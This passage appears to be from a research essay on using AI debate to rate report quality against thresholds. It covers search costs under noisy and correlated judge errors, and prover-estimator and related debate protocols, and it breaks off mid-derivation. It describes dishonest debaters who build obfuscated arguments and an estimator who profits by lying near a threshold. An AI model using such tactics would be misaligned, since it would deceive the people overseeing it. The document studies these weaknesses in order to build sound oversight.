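All the debates described above were about questions with a right or wrong answer, such as whether a program passes its tests, a grid matches, or a suspect is guilty. No published experiment appears to have held debates about whether an output's quality reaches a given level and compared the verdicts with known ratings. Elasky and colleagues leave tasks with graded marks to future work, and Kenton and colleagues leave tasks that have no automatic check. An experimenter could test such debates directly and fairly simply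 by planting a known number of false claims in a set of reports, holding debates at several thresholds, and counting the errors in each direction at each margin.

One result suggests that the wording of the question would matter a great deal. Elasky and colleagues report that in their previous experiments on BigCodeBench, a collection of programming tasks, debate raised the judge's false positive rate to 90%, from 30% when the judge saw only the solution. They traced this to tasks whose descriptions conflicted with their tests, and an automated review later flagged problems in 57% of the 1,140 tasks. When the standard was unclear, the debaters could argue about it. They could do the same with "Is this report's quality at least 0.7?" unless the trainer ties the number to something countable, such as the share of claims that hold.

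## How many debates are needed when the judge makes mistakes?

A binary search over 16 levels takes four debates, and a wrong verdict in any of them leads to the wrong level. If each debate goes wrong with probability *p*, independently of the others, all four are right with probability (1 − *p*)⁴. This is 0.66 for *p* = 0.1, so about one report in three ends up on the wrong level, and 0.32 for *p* = 0.25. Experiments on debate have found error rates both lower and higher than these two values of *p*.

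A mistake in the first debate causes the largest error. If all 96 claims in a report hold, a single mistake in the fourth debate places the report one level too low, in the third two levels, in the second four, and in the first eight, which is half the scale. The example report, with 64 true claims, is nearer the middle, so a mistake in the first debate moves it less. If the judge wrongly says no at 48, the next thresholds are 24, 36 and 42. The judge correctly says yes to each, which places the report at 42 to 47 true claims, three levels too low.

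The trainer can't detect this from the verdicts, because a perfect judge would also answer no, yes, yes, yes for a report with 45 true claims. Plain binary search discards the correct half of the scale after the wrong verdict at 48 and never goes back to it.

### Repeating each debate

The obvious remedy is to hold every debate several times and go with the majority. At *p* = 0.1, three debates per step (12 in all) give the right level 89% of the time and five per step (20 in all) give it 97% of the time, so five is the smallest odd number that reaches 95%. At *p* = 0.25, the trainer needs 17 per step (68 in all) to reach 95%.

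Fixing the number of votes in advance wastes debates, because the first few often decide the result. The trainer can instead hold debates in pairs at each threshold until both verdicts in a pair agree, then accept that verdict. At *p* = 0.1, a pair agrees 82% of the time, and one in 82 agreed verdicts is wrong. The whole search then takes 9.8 debates on average and finds the right level 95% of the time. At *p* = 0.25, the trainer can wait until one answer is four verdicts ahead at each threshold, and the whole search takes about 31 debates on average for the same reliability.

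### Keeping every level in play

*Noisy binary search* never rules a level out completely. The trainer starts by giving each level a probability, which is 1/16 if nothing is known about the report. The trainer then rescales these probabilities after every answer, as Dereniowski, Łukasiewicz and Uznański (2021) explain in *Noisy searching*. The next threshold is the one that splits the total probability most evenly.

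Suppose the first debate, at 48, ends in a yes, and *p* = 0.1. A report with at least 48 true claims gets a yes 90% of the time, and a report with fewer gets one 10% of the time. The trainer multiplies the probability of each upper level, 0.0625, by 0.9 and the probability of each lower level, also 0.0625, by 0.1, then divides each result by 0.5, the overall chance of a yes. Each of the eight upper levels now has a probability of 0.1125, and each lower level has 0.0125. The lower half keeps a total probability of 0.1, whereas plain binary search would have reduced it to zero.

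That remainder lets the search recover from a mistake. Suppose the judge wrongly says no at 48 and then correctly says yes at 24, 36 and 42. Plain binary search would stop and report 42 to 47 claims. The noisy version gives that level a probability of 0.49 and the levels from 48 upwards a combined 0.44. The threshold that now splits the probability most evenly is 48, so the trainer debates it again. If the judge gets it right this time, the probability that the report has at least 48 true claims rises to 0.88, and the search moves to the upper half.

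Gu and Xu (2023), in *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting*, worked out how many comparisons such a search takes on average:

(1 − δ) log₂(*n*) / *I*(*p*) + 2 log₂(1/δ) / ((1 − 2*p*) log₂((1 − *p*)/*p*))

In this formula, *n* is the number of levels, *p* is the judge's error rate, and δ is the highest chance of a wrong final answer that the trainer will accept. *I*(*p*) = 1 + *p* log₂ *p* + (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) is the information in one verdict, in bits. It is 1 for a perfect judge, 0.53 at *p* = 0.1, 0.19 at *p* = 0.25, and 0 for a judge who guesses at random. Identifying one of 16 levels takes log₂ 16 = 4 bits, and the first term is roughly the number of verdicts needed to get that much information.

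The second term covers the debates needed to make sure of the answer. Each further debate at one threshold shifts the odds towards the right answer by (1 − 2*p*) log₂((1 − *p*)/*p*) doublings on average, and reducing the chance of error to δ takes about log₂(1/δ) doublings. The factor of 2 is there because a level has two edges. For the example report, the trainer has to be sure of the yes at 60 and the no at 66.

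For 16 levels and δ = 0.05, the two terms are 7.2 and 3.4 at *p* = 0.1, which add up to about 11 debates. At *p* = 0.25, they are 20.1 and 10.9, or about 31 debates in total.

| Method for 16 levels | Debates at *p* = 0.1 | Debates at *p* = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain binary search | 4 (right 66% of the time) | 4 (right 32% of the time) |
| Majority vote at each step | 20 (97%) | 68 (95%) |
| Repeat until one answer is far enough ahead | 9.8 on average (95%) | 31 on average (95%) |
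| Gu and Xu's formula, δ = 0.05 | 10.6 on average | 31 on average |

Gu and Xu proved that the formula gives the necessary and sufficient number of comparisons up to a factor that approaches 1 as *n* grows, but 16 is not a large *n*. At *p* = 0.1, waiting for two verdicts to agree needs slightly fewer comparisons than the formula gives, so the figures of 11 and 31 are rough estimates, not minimums.

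Gretta and Price (2023) show in *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* that a searcher can obtain the saving from the factor (1 − δ) by skipping the search on a small share of occasions and answering at random. A trainer who wants every report rated properly should therefore ignore this saving. Some searches will also take more queries than the average. Dereniowski and colleagues give a version with a fixed number of queries, but that number includes extra terms whose exact size they leave open.

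By this formula, doubling the number of levels on the scale adds only about two debates at *p* = 0.1 and five at *p* = 0.25. But this assumes that the judge errs no more often when the thresholds are closer together, which is hard to believe.

### When the judge is close to a coin toss

A real judge probably makes more mistakes near the true value. Gretta and Price allow for this with a model that Karp and Kleinberg first proposed in 2007. In the model, each coin in a row has an unknown chance of heads, and the only assumption is that the chances never fall along the row. The task is to find where the chance crosses a target, such as one half, to within a tolerance ε. One of their examples is finding the dose of a poison that kills half of a population, where tests at nearby doses give almost the same result.

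In a ladder, each threshold corresponds to a coin, and heads means the judge says no. The chance of a no rises from near 0 to near 1 as the threshold increases, and the goal of the search is to find where it crosses one half.

This search takes roughly log₂(*n*)/*C* queries. When the target is one half, *C* is the information in a verdict that is ε away from an even chance, *I*(½ − ε), or roughly 2.9ε². Halving the tolerance ε therefore quadruples the number of queries. If the judge's answers split 55 to 45, each verdict provides about 0.007 bits, and a search over 16 levels takes about 550 queries. Majority voting at that error rate would take about 500 debates at each of the four steps. These totals leave out smaller terms, which can matter in practice. Gretta and Price spent 28% of their queries on a stage that is negligible in theory.

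Few reports should need 550 debates, because that figure covers the case where the judge is split 55 to 45 on every threshold. If only one or two thresholds are that unclear, a search that adapted to the easy ones could need far fewer debates, but Gretta and Price leave such a method to future work. The trainer can also choose a wider tolerance. With ε = 0.25, any place where the judge says yes between 25% and 75% of the time is an acceptable answer, and the main part of the query count falls to about 21. This loses little precision if the judge goes from mostly yes to mostly no within a few claims.

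Rating scales rarely have 1,000 levels, so a trainer can just repeat debates instead of using a more complex algorithm. In Gretta and Price's experiments, with a tolerance of 0.1, their method beat simple repetition only above about 1,000 positions. With a billion positions, simple repetition used 2.3 times as many queries as their method. Two older algorithms, whose query counts grow more slowly in theory, did worse than simple repetition.

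This search finds the judge's own tipping point. If the judge consistently overrates the report, that point is too high, and a smaller tolerance locates it more precisely without correcting the error.

### One round or several

The search methods need fewer debates because they choose each threshold based on earlier verdicts. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Optimal Bounds for Noisy Computing*, compared this with fixing all the queries in advance. For *K* positions and a given error rate, the number of queries needed is proportional to log *K* when each query can depend on earlier answers, and to *K* when all the queries are fixed in advance.

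The gap is already visible with 16 levels and *p* = 0.1. To finish in one round, a trainer can hold five debates at each of the 15 thresholds and choose the level that agrees with the most verdicts. This takes 75 debates and is right about 98% of the time. A binary search that uses the majority verdict of five debates at each step is nearly as accurate and takes 20 debates over four rounds. As a compromise, the trainer can test three thresholds per round, which takes 30 debates over two rounds. With 32 levels, the one-round method would need 155 debates and the binary search 25.

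Each round of a search takes time, but a trainer with thousands of reports can run a separate search for each one in parallel. The total number of debates then matters much more than the wait, which is a reason to search. If people are judging and somebody needs the rating today, a single round may be worth the extra debates.

### Correcting the random-threshold average

A random threshold needs only one debate per report, and errors affect it differently. If the judge has the same error rate at every threshold and favours neither answer, the earlier formula for the expected share of yeses simplifies to

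*p* + (1 − 2*p*)*v*

Such errors pull every average towards one half, except for a report whose value is exactly one half, which keeps the same average. The example report should average 0.667, but it averages 0.633 at *p* = 0.1 and 0.583 at *p* = 0.25, equivalent to 61 and 56 true claims.

To correct for the judge's mistakes, the trainer subtracts *p* from the share of yeses and divides the result by 1 − 2*p*. This is a special case of a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common something is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) apply the general version, with separate error rates for yes and no, to AI judges.

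The division also magnifies the noise. Reaching a standard error of 0.05 on the example report takes 89 random-threshold debates with a perfect judge, 145 at *p* = 0.1 and 389 at *p* = 0.25, even if the trainer knows *p* exactly. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the judge is barely better than chance. For instance, if the true error rate is 0.45 and the trainer estimates it at 0.48, the corrected value of the example report is 0.92.

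The correction can also make the estimate worse if errors occur mainly near the true value. Suppose the judge is always right about the example report at thresholds below 52 and above 76, and the chance of a yes falls in a straight line from 1 to 0 in between. The wrong noes below 64 then cancel the wrong yeses above it, so the average is already correct at 2/3. The judge's error rate over the whole scale is about 6%, and correcting for it would raise the estimate from 64 claims to 66. The trainer therefore has to know how the error rate varies with the margin before correcting anything.

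For training, the pull towards one half may not need correcting. It multiplies the difference between any two expected rewards by 1 − 2*p*, which slows learning, but a better report still gets a higher reward on average. This holds only if the judge's error rate is the same for every report.

### Mistakes that repeat themselves

Every count of debates so far assumes that the judge's errors are independent. Some of the variation in AI judges' verdicts is independent. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) reports that rerunning an unchanged AI judge altered 21.2% of individual outcomes but moved the overall score by only about a point. Repetition can average out such noise, but it can't remove a mistake that the judge makes every time.

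Suppose a judge has an error rate of 0.1 because something about the case misleads it on every vote in 6% of debates, and it errs at random about 4% of the time in the rest. Taking the majority of five votes nearly eliminates the random errors but leaves the 6%. If each step of a four-step search independently has that 6% chance of misleading the judge, the search is right about 78% of the time, compared with the 97% expected if all errors were independent. Even a thousand votes per step would not improve it. *Odds Law* (2026) proves more generally that, as the number of votes grows, the chance of a wrong majority falls to, but not below, the probability that a shared cause has made the voters worse than chance.

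More votes can make the result less accurate. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found that, for small models, taking a majority over 64 samples hurt on most problems in a hard science benchmark. When a model's most likely answer is wrong, adding votes makes the majority more likely to choose it. The efficient methods have the same weakness, because a misled judge gives the same wrong verdict twice, and a trainer who waits for two verdicts to agree then accepts it immediately.

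Agreement among different judges is also weaker evidence than it looks. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, verdicts on which all nine AI judges agreed were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected if the judges had erred independently. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested three frontier models from different companies, each 91% to 93% accurate at picking the better of two answers. All three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Adding five weaker open-weight models to a panel of six frontier models doubled its effective number of votes, from 1.9 to 3.8. But the combined panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, slightly below the 93.3% for the majority of the three frontier models alone.

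Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, consider asking one model the same yes-or-no question several times about each of many items to learn the share of items for which yes is correct. They prove that if the model's errors may depend on each other in any way, then without outside information about its accuracy, the share could be anything from 0 to 1. This is because the model might answer in exactly the same pattern whether the truth is yes or no, which would make its answers uninformative, and nothing in the answers rules this out. Assuming that items whose correct answer is yes get at least as many yeses as the others doesn't help, because a model that treats both alike also satisfies that assumption.

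This applies directly to random-threshold debates, where the share of debates in which yes is correct equals the average value of the reports. Here too the trainer needs some reports of known value. Let *a* be the lowest plausible chance that the judge says yes when yes is right, *b* the lowest plausible chance that the judge says no when no is right, and *w* the observed share of yeses. Chen and colleagues show that the true share lies between (*w* + *b* − 1)/*b* and *w*/*a*. If 63.3% of the verdicts are yes and the judge is right at least 90% of the time in both cases, the average value is between 0.59 and 0.70, which is 57 to 68 claims out of 96. These limits hold however strongly the errors depend on each other, and repeating the same debates doesn't narrow them.

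Keeping all the repeated answers, rather than only their average, helps somewhat. In a simulation by Chen and colleagues, the true share was 0.65 and the model answered five times per item. With accuracy of at least 70% on both kinds of item, the average answer alone put the share between 0.38 and 0.81. Counting how many items got no yeses, one yes, two yeses and so on narrowed the range to 0.48–0.78.

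With several judges, it also helps to record which judge gave each verdict. Chen and colleagues reanalysed data from a toxicity task that Cheng and colleagues studied in 2024. GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude-2 each labelled 1,000 texts as toxic or not, and experts found 65% of the texts toxic. Chen and colleagues could place the toxic share between 35% and 73% using only the number of judges who called each text toxic. Including which judge gave each verdict narrowed the range to between 50% and 71%. Nearly all of that gain came from GPT-4, the most accurate of the three, whose verdicts alone gave the same range.

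## What does debate theory assume about values close to the threshold?

In the simplest theoretical setting, a report that misses the threshold by one claim is as easy to reject as one that misses it by fifty. This setting assumes that people always judge a small claim correctly and that both debaters can check every claim in a report. Under these assumptions, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024) proved in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that a very short debate is enough. Alice writes out every step of her argument, Bob points to one step, and the judge checks only that one. If Alice argues that the example report reaches the threshold of 66, at least two of the claims she marks as true are false, and Bob can point to either.

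People disagree about many claims, and a debater may know that an argument is wrong without knowing where the error is. Theorists have designed a separate protocol for each problem. Both protocols give weaker guarantees, or none, when the value is close to the threshold.

### When people disagree about the claims

To allow for disagreement, Brown-Cohen and colleagues model a human judgement as the answer of a randomly chosen person. A procedure that relies on such judgements is therefore also random, and answers yes with some probability. The theory covers a question only if this probability is above 2/3 when the right answer is yes and below 1/3 when it is no, so it excludes questions whose probability falls in between.

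Debate theory leaves out many possible quality ratings. The simplest random procedure is to pick one claim from the report and ask a random person whether it is true. If people agree about every claim, the chance of a yes equals the report's value. The theory then excludes every report with 32 to 64 true claims, including the example report, whose value is exactly 2/3.

In the debate, Alice carries out the procedure one step at a time. At each step she states the probability that a person would say yes, and the debaters each supply a random number. The two numbers together determine the outcome of the step, so neither debater can rig it. Bob may stop the debate at any step and dispute Alice's probability. For example, Alice might be reviewing studies of caffeine and learning, and state a 3/4 chance that a person would find a clear flaw in one study. If Bob objects, the judge asks a sample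 of people, and Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 3/4. If Bob never objects, the outcome of the last step is the verdict. An honest Alice wins at least 3/5 of the time when yes is right, and a dishonest Alice wins at most 2/5 of the time when no is right. Repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict makes the result more reliable.

The excluded range between 1/3 and 2/3 matters less if the trainer keeps the share of yeses instead of the majority verdict, because the inequalities in the proof hold for any probability. For the example report, they imply that an honest Alice can get a yes in at least 63% of debates and an honest Bob can keep that share to at most 71%. The share of yeses over many debates would therefore be a fair estimate of 2/3, as it is when the trainer draws claims at random. Within the excluded range, the trainer loses only the guarantee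 that repeating the debate will settle on the right verdict.

The protocol also requires the procedure to tolerate small errors in human judgement. A procedure is *K-Lipschitz* if changing the probabilities of the human answers by at most δ always changes the probability of a final yes by less than *K*δ. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a yes-or-no survey, where small errors barely move the average answer but a single error changes whether the number of yeses is odd or even. The last binary digit of a report's count of true claims can also be changed by a single error, which is another reason not to hold debates about digits.

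When Bob disputes a probability, the judge has to estimate it precisely enough to tell a harmless error from one that could change the result. The allowed error shrinks in proportion to 1/*K*, so the number of people to ask grows with *K*². For *K* = 1, the published protocol lets Alice be wrong by about 1/600 and requires almost 20 million judgements on the disputed step. These constants are artefacts of the proof, and the version the researchers checked in the proof assistant Lean has different ones, but the growth with *K*² would remain.

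Threshold questions can have a very large *K*. Suppose the procedure asks a random person about each of the 96 claims and returns yes if at least 66 claims get a yes. Suppose also that a report has exactly 66 true claims and everyone at first judges all 96 correctly. If 1% of people came to doubt each true claim, the chance of a final yes would fall from 100% to 52%. *K* is therefore at least 48, and smaller doubts raise it towards 66. For a report with 72 true claims, the same doubts would change the result about once in 100,000 tries, and *K* would be about 6.5. The judge would then need about a hundredth as many judgements as for the first report.

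However, *K* has to cover every report the procedure might face. To keep *K* at about 6.5, the trainer would have to exclude all reports with 64 to 71 true claims, including the example report, which has 64.

### Mistakes that nobody can find

The second problem appeared in experiments with human debaters. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that a dishonest debater can often build an argument that both sides know is wrong, but in which neither can identify the faulty step. They called this the *obfuscated arguments problem*.

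Their simplest example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test shows that it is not prime, but finding its prime factors is extremely hard. A dishonest debater picks some number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. At least one of these claims must be false, but an honest opponent who could reliably identify a false one could also factor the number. The judge sees one debater who trusts a long argument and another who insists that it contains a mistake somewhere. An honest debater with a long, correct argument can face the same objection.

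Barnes and Christiano didn't think this trick would fool a judge, but they found subtler versions of it for all the physics questions they were studying. The dishonest debater repeatedly chooses a plausible sub-claim that has about a 50% chance of being true even if the main answer is wrong. After enough steps, the argument contains several false sub-claims that together support the wrong answer. Honest arguments were not much easier to check. In one set of examples, each honest argument had around 30 parts, even though less than half of it was written out. The judge often needed to be at least 99% sure about a part to side with the honest debater.

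They concluded that debate can be trusted only where a random search would find a flaw, either because the argument is short or because the conclusion can be wrong only if the argument has many flaws. In a threshold debate, whether a random search works depends on how far the true count is from the threshold. If Alice marks 66 claims as true in a report where only 33 hold, at least half of her marks are wrong, and Bob can find a wrong one in a couple of random picks. If 64 hold, as few as two of her 66 marks may be wrong, and a random pick would then have only a 1 in 33 chance of finding one.

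### Prover-estimator debate

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues removed Bob's need to find the mistake. Alice, the *prover*, makes an argument, and Bob, the *estimator*, only says how likely each part of it is to be true. The debate runs as follows:

1. Alice answers yes or no, and Bob gives the probability that the right answer is yes. A random draw using Bob's probability produces a yes or a no, and Alice earns a small opening reward if it matches her answer.
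2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too low, too high or about right, and splits the claim into sub-claims.
3. Bob gives a probability for each possible combination of true and false sub-claims.
4. If Bob's new probabilities imply a different probability for the original claim, Alice gains when she predicted the direction of the change and loses when she predicted the opposite.
5. Alice picks one sub-claim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat for it.
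6. After the last split, a human judges the remaining small claim. Alice gains or loses according to how far Bob's probability was from the human's answer, and in which direction.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains. The stakes grow each round by a factor ρ, which the trainer sets in advance. With ρ = 4 and a single split, the opening reward is 1/16, and the stakes are 1/4 in the next round and 1 in the last. If Bob lies early, he must later either contradict himself or disagree with the human, and the higher stakes are meant to make up for whatever Alice lost before that.

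For example, a report might have only 63 true claims when the threshold is 64. Alice marks 64 claims as true. Bob knows that one mark is wrong but not which, so he gives "at least 64" a probability of zero and says that exactly one of the 64 marked claims is false, with each equally likely to be the false one. Each marked claim then has a 63/64 probability of being true. If Alice can't find the false claim either, she picks one blindly and gains nothing on average.

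But Bob can say the same thing about the example report, where all 64 marked claims hold. An honest Alice picks one claim, the human confirms it, and she gains 1/64, or about 0.016. If Bob had told the truth, he would have had to give up the opening reward of 1/16, or about 0.063. He loses less by lying, even though Alice's answer is right and she can answer every question about it.

At a threshold of 48, Bob does worse by telling the same lie than by telling the truth. To deny that the report has at least 48 true claims, he must say that 17 of the 64 are false. By his account, each claim then has a 27% chance of being false, so he loses about 0.27 when the human confirms the one that Alice picks. He could contradict himself earlier instead, but he would still lose 0.25. If he told the truth, he would lose only 0.063.

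### Measuring how fragile an argument is

The condition that separates these cases is *ρ-stability*. Write *z* for the correct answers to the sub-claims and *M*(*z*) for the conclusion they support. Now let *z′* be a random set of answers in which each sub-claim is wrong with probability at most ε. The errors may be related to one another in any way. The split is ρ-stable if, for every ε above zero and every such *z′*,

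P[*M*(*z′*) ≠ *M*(*z*)] ≤ ρε

The chance of a wrong conclusion is at most ρ times the largest chance of error in any single sub-claim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the example of a drug that two thirds of studies find effective. Overturning that majority takes errors in a sixth of all studies, which is a quarter of the favourable ones. If a random quarter of the favourable studies are wrong, each favourable study has a 1/4 chance of error and the conclusion is certain to be wrong, so ρ is 4.

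The same calculation gives the smallest possible ρ for a threshold debate about the example report, if Alice splits the question directly into the 96 claims:

| Threshold | Right answer | Misjudged claims needed to change it | Smallest ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | Yes | 41 of the 64 true claims | 1.6 |
| 48 | Yes | 17 of the 64 true claims | 3.8 |
| 54 | Yes | 11 of the 64 true claims | 5.8 |
| 60 | Yes | 5 of the 64 true claims | 12.8 |
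| 66 | No | 2 of the 32 false claims | 16 |
| 72 | No | 8 of the 32 false claims | 4 |
| 90 | No | 26 of the 32 false claims | 1.2 |

An older condition, called *(ε, ρ)-stability*, uses ρ for a different quantity. The 2025 version of the paper used this condition to limit errors in conditional probabilities, meaning the probability of each sub-claim given the answers to the ones before it. That version's main theorem contained an error, which the July 2026 revision corrected by limiting errors in each sub-claim's overall probability instead. For example, Bob's lie at the threshold of 64 gives each claim a 1/64 chance of being false, which is a small error. But once the first 63 claims have turned out true, the lie implies that the last one is certainly false, which is a huge conditional error. A rule that allows only small conditional errors therefore does not cover this lie. The corrected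 ρ is fractional block sensitivity, the measure on which Li and colleagues base their 2026 protocol.

### True claims that the prover can't defend

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two main results. The first, *completeness*, is that an honest Alice can guarantee herself an average reward of 1/ρ^(*d*+1) whatever Bob does, where *d* is the number of successive splits, if she knows the answers to all the sub-claims and her splits are ρ-stable. The second, *soundness*, is that for any strategy Alice uses, some Bob can limit her average reward to about 1/ρ^(*d*+1) times the share of questions she answers correctly. This Bob needs only moderately more computation than Alice if each split has few sub-claims.

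Only completeness depends on stability. Bob can defeat a false claim even if Alice's argument for it is unstable, but he may also defeat a true claim for which she has no stable argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe this as erring on the side of safety, because the protocol can't distinguish true from false claims when the arguments for them are unstable.

On the example report's ladder, with ρ set to 4, completeness covers a yes at thresholds up to 48 and a no at 72 and above. It doesn't cover the right answers at 54, 60 and 66. If Alice failed to defend the true yeses at 54 and 60 and the trainer recorded both as noes, the report would be placed two levels too low, at 48 to 53. Setting ρ to 16 would cover the whole ladder, but with a single split the guaranteed reward for honesty would shrink from 1/16 to 1/256.

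Whether a rating that is too low counts as safe depends on the question. If Alice fails to defend "this report is at least this good", the report looks worse than it is. If she fails to defend "this behaviour does less than this much harm", the behaviour looks more harmful than it is, which is usually the safer mistake. But if the claim were "this behaviour does at least this much harm", a failed defence would make a harmful behaviour look better than it is. The trainer should therefore give Alice the claim that would be more dangerous to accept wrongly.

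The guarantees are also averages over many questions, so a ladder's errors can all fall where they do the most harm. Under a further theorem, training that reaches the right equilibrium will lead Alice to answer more than 1 − 5ε of questions correctly, which is more than 90% for ε = 0.02. But one wrong answer in 15 is enough to put a report on the wrong level, so every report could be wrong by one level while Alice answered 93% of questions correctly. The theorem also requires stable arguments for almost every question. With ρ = 4, a single split and ε = 0.02, at most one question in 800 may lack a stable argument, but three of the 15 questions on the example report's ladder lack one.

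Even these figures are optimistic, because they apply only if Alice splits the question into all 96 claims at once. In the proof, Bob's work grows with 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of sub-claims in a split, so *q* has to be small. Alice could instead keep halving the report, as in the debate about primes, but then both of her counts must be right at every step. Each split has a ρ of 2 however wide the margin is, and seven successive splits reduce the guaranteed reward to 1/256. To benefit from a wide margin, she would need a way to combine groups of claims that still works if some groups fall short.

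### Voting over independent evidence

A natural repair is to support each small claim with several pieces of evidence and go with the majority. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) reports a proof that stable arguments exist whenever the small claims have enough independent evidence. The construction follows a method of correcting errors by majority vote that goes back to John von Neumann.

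More evidence per claim can help a lot. Suppose a report has exactly the 64 true claims needed for a yes, so the judge must get all 64 right, and each piece of evidence misleads the judge 10% of the time. With one piece per claim, the judge gets all 64 right about 0.1% of the time. If the judge follows the majority of 11 independent pieces per claim, this rises to 98%. The report is still exactly at the threshold, but the judge is much less likely to make the one mistake that would change the verdict.

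All of this depends on the evidence being independent. Eleven articles that repeat the same press release provide little more evidence than one, and the protocol cannot detect this. Brown-Cohen and Irving say that a trainer needs some reason to believe that the pieces of evidence are independent, and ask whether a human judge with three pieces could tell whether they are. Experiments with panels of AI judges give reason for doubt, since nine judges can provide only about as much information as two independent ones.

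The repair also relies on the 2025 definition of stability, which the main text of the 2026 revision no longer includes. The corrected definition lets Bob say that errors in the evidence occur together. He can dispute the yes answer at 64 by saying that six of the 11 pieces of evidence behind one unknown claim are wrong. ρ is then about 117, compared with 64 when each claim has no separate evidence, so the extra votes make the argument more fragile by the corrected measure.

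Barnes, who had helped discover the obfuscated arguments problem, commented on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post. Barnes admired the technical work but thought it should not substantially change anyone's view of whether such arguments are a problem for this family of methods. Irving agreed, and added that most later experiments had been too weak to detect the problem. Jacob Pfau suggested that the result should still be significant news to most people who knew about the problem, because it showed that obfuscation threatens only completeness. Barnes replied that it had always been a completeness problem, since anyone can avoid accepting false claims by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, and the hard part is accepting the honest arguments that look the same. Barnes thought the new protocol did not solve the original examples.

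Barnes is right that, close to the threshold, an honest Alice and a dishonest one can present arguments that look almost identical. The protocol protects the trainer from the dishonest Alice by rejecting both arguments.

Another commenter asked which claims might lack a stable argument. Barnes pointed to arguments in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step to be correct. Barnes said the 2025 definition ruled out such arguments altogether. The corrected definition allows them, but a conclusion that needs all of its *q* sub-claims to hold has a ρ of *q*. For a report of 96 claims, the extreme case is the question "are all 96 true?" If the answer is yes, ρ is 96, and Bob can deny it by saying that one claim is false without saying which.

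## How much does each extra bit of precision cost?

Each time a trainer halves the range in which a report's value could lie, the search grows by only one debate, but the total checking roughly doubles. This is because ρ, the measure of how easily a few hidden errors can change a conclusion, rises as the threshold gets closer to the value. In prover-estimator debate, a high ρ shrinks Alice's reward for honesty. In Li and colleagues' proposed protocol, ρ instead determines how many times the trainer has to repeat the debate, so we can add up the checking a rating requires.

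### Checking one claim at random

In this protocol, Bob doesn't need to know which of Alice's claims are false, or even to estimate how likely each one is. He only needs to understand how her argument fits together. A single run goes as follows:

1. Alice answers yes or no.
2. She splits the question into sub-claims and marks each one true or false. Her marks must lead to her answer under a rule that everyone accepted at the start, such as a majority vote.
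3. Bob works out ρ from her marks. If it is above a limit that the trainer has set, Alice loses.
4. Otherwise Bob picks one sub-claim at random, and Alice defends her mark on it by going through steps 2 to 4 again.
5. After *d* splits, a human judges the last sub-claim. Alice wins if her mark on it was right.

Suppose the question is whether most published papers support a modelling assumption, and Alice says that two thirds of them do. If she is wrong about the majority, at least a quarter of the papers she counts as supportive aren't, so ρ is 4, as with the drug studies. Bob picks a paper at random from those she counts as supportive, which gives him at least a 1/4 chance of exposing her. Over eleven runs, he would have at least a 95% chance of catching her.

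Now suppose Alice says that 50 of 99 papers support the assumption. A single miscounted paper would overturn the majority, and Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it. Here ρ is 50, compared with 4 when she claims two thirds. If the trainer's limit is 10, Alice loses at once, even if all 50 papers do support the assumption. Li and colleagues consider this restriction natural because human judgements are fuzzy, and they think an argument that depends on every judgement being right deserves suspicion.

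An honest Alice who knows the answers and can stay under the limit wins every run. If her answer is wrong, Bob has at least a 1/ρ chance at each split of picking a sub-claim that she has also marked wrongly, so the human has at least a 1/ρ^*d* chance of catching her in each run. About 3ρ^*d* runs are enough to catch a wrong answer 95% of the time. With a ρ of 4 and three successive splits into 99 papers, that is 191 runs, whereas judging everything would mean checking 970,299 sub-claims. But the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of splits, and ten splits at the same ρ would take more than three million runs.

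The guarantee holds for each question separately, unlike that of prover-estimator debate, which holds only on average. Bob also does much less work. In a threshold debate he counts Alice's marks and draws a claim at random, so she can split the question into all 96 claims at once.

### Working out ρ for any threshold

A set of sub-claims is a *sensitive block* if reversing all of Alice's marks in it would change the conclusion. To find ρ, Bob gives each sub-claim *i* a weight *t*ᵢ of zero or more, so that the weights in every sensitive block add up to at least 1. The fractional block sensitivity is the smallest total that makes this possible:

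ρ = min Σ *t*ᵢ, where Σ*ᵢ*∈*B* *t*ᵢ ≥ 1 for every sensitive block *B*

Bob then picks each sub-claim with probability proportional to its weight. If Alice's answer is wrong, the sub-claims she marked falsely form a sensitive block, because correcting them changes the conclusion. That block has a weight of at least 1 out of a total of ρ, so Bob picks one of its sub-claims with probability at least 1/ρ.

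The measure comes from query complexity, the study of how many queries a procedure must make about its input. According to *On Fractional Block Sensitivity* (Kulkarni and Tal, 2016), it is within a constant factor of an older measure called randomised certificate complexity. *Fractional certificates for bounded functions* (Lovett and Zhang, 2022) gives an equivalent definition in terms of probability, in which ρ is the largest number for which one can draw a sensitive block at random with each sub-claim having at most a 1/ρ chance of being in it.

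Li and colleagues don't give a general formula for thresholds. The formulas and costs below are new calculations from their definition, not published results.

Suppose *k* of a report's *n* claims hold, Alice marks them all correctly, and the question is whether at least *T* hold. A yes answer changes only if at least *k* − *T* + 1 of the true claims turn out to be false. Bob can give each true claim a weight of 1/(*k* − *T* + 1), which puts a weight of at least 1 on every sensitive block and makes the total *k*/(*k* − *T* + 1). No smaller total is possible. A random set of *k* − *T* + 1 true claims includes each true claim with probability (*k* − *T* + 1)/*k*, so the set's expected weight is that fraction of the true claims' total weight. Every such set is a sensitive block, so its expected weight must be at least 1.

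If the answer is no, it changes when *T* − *k* of the *n* − *k* false claims turn out to be true, and the same argument applies to the false claims. So:

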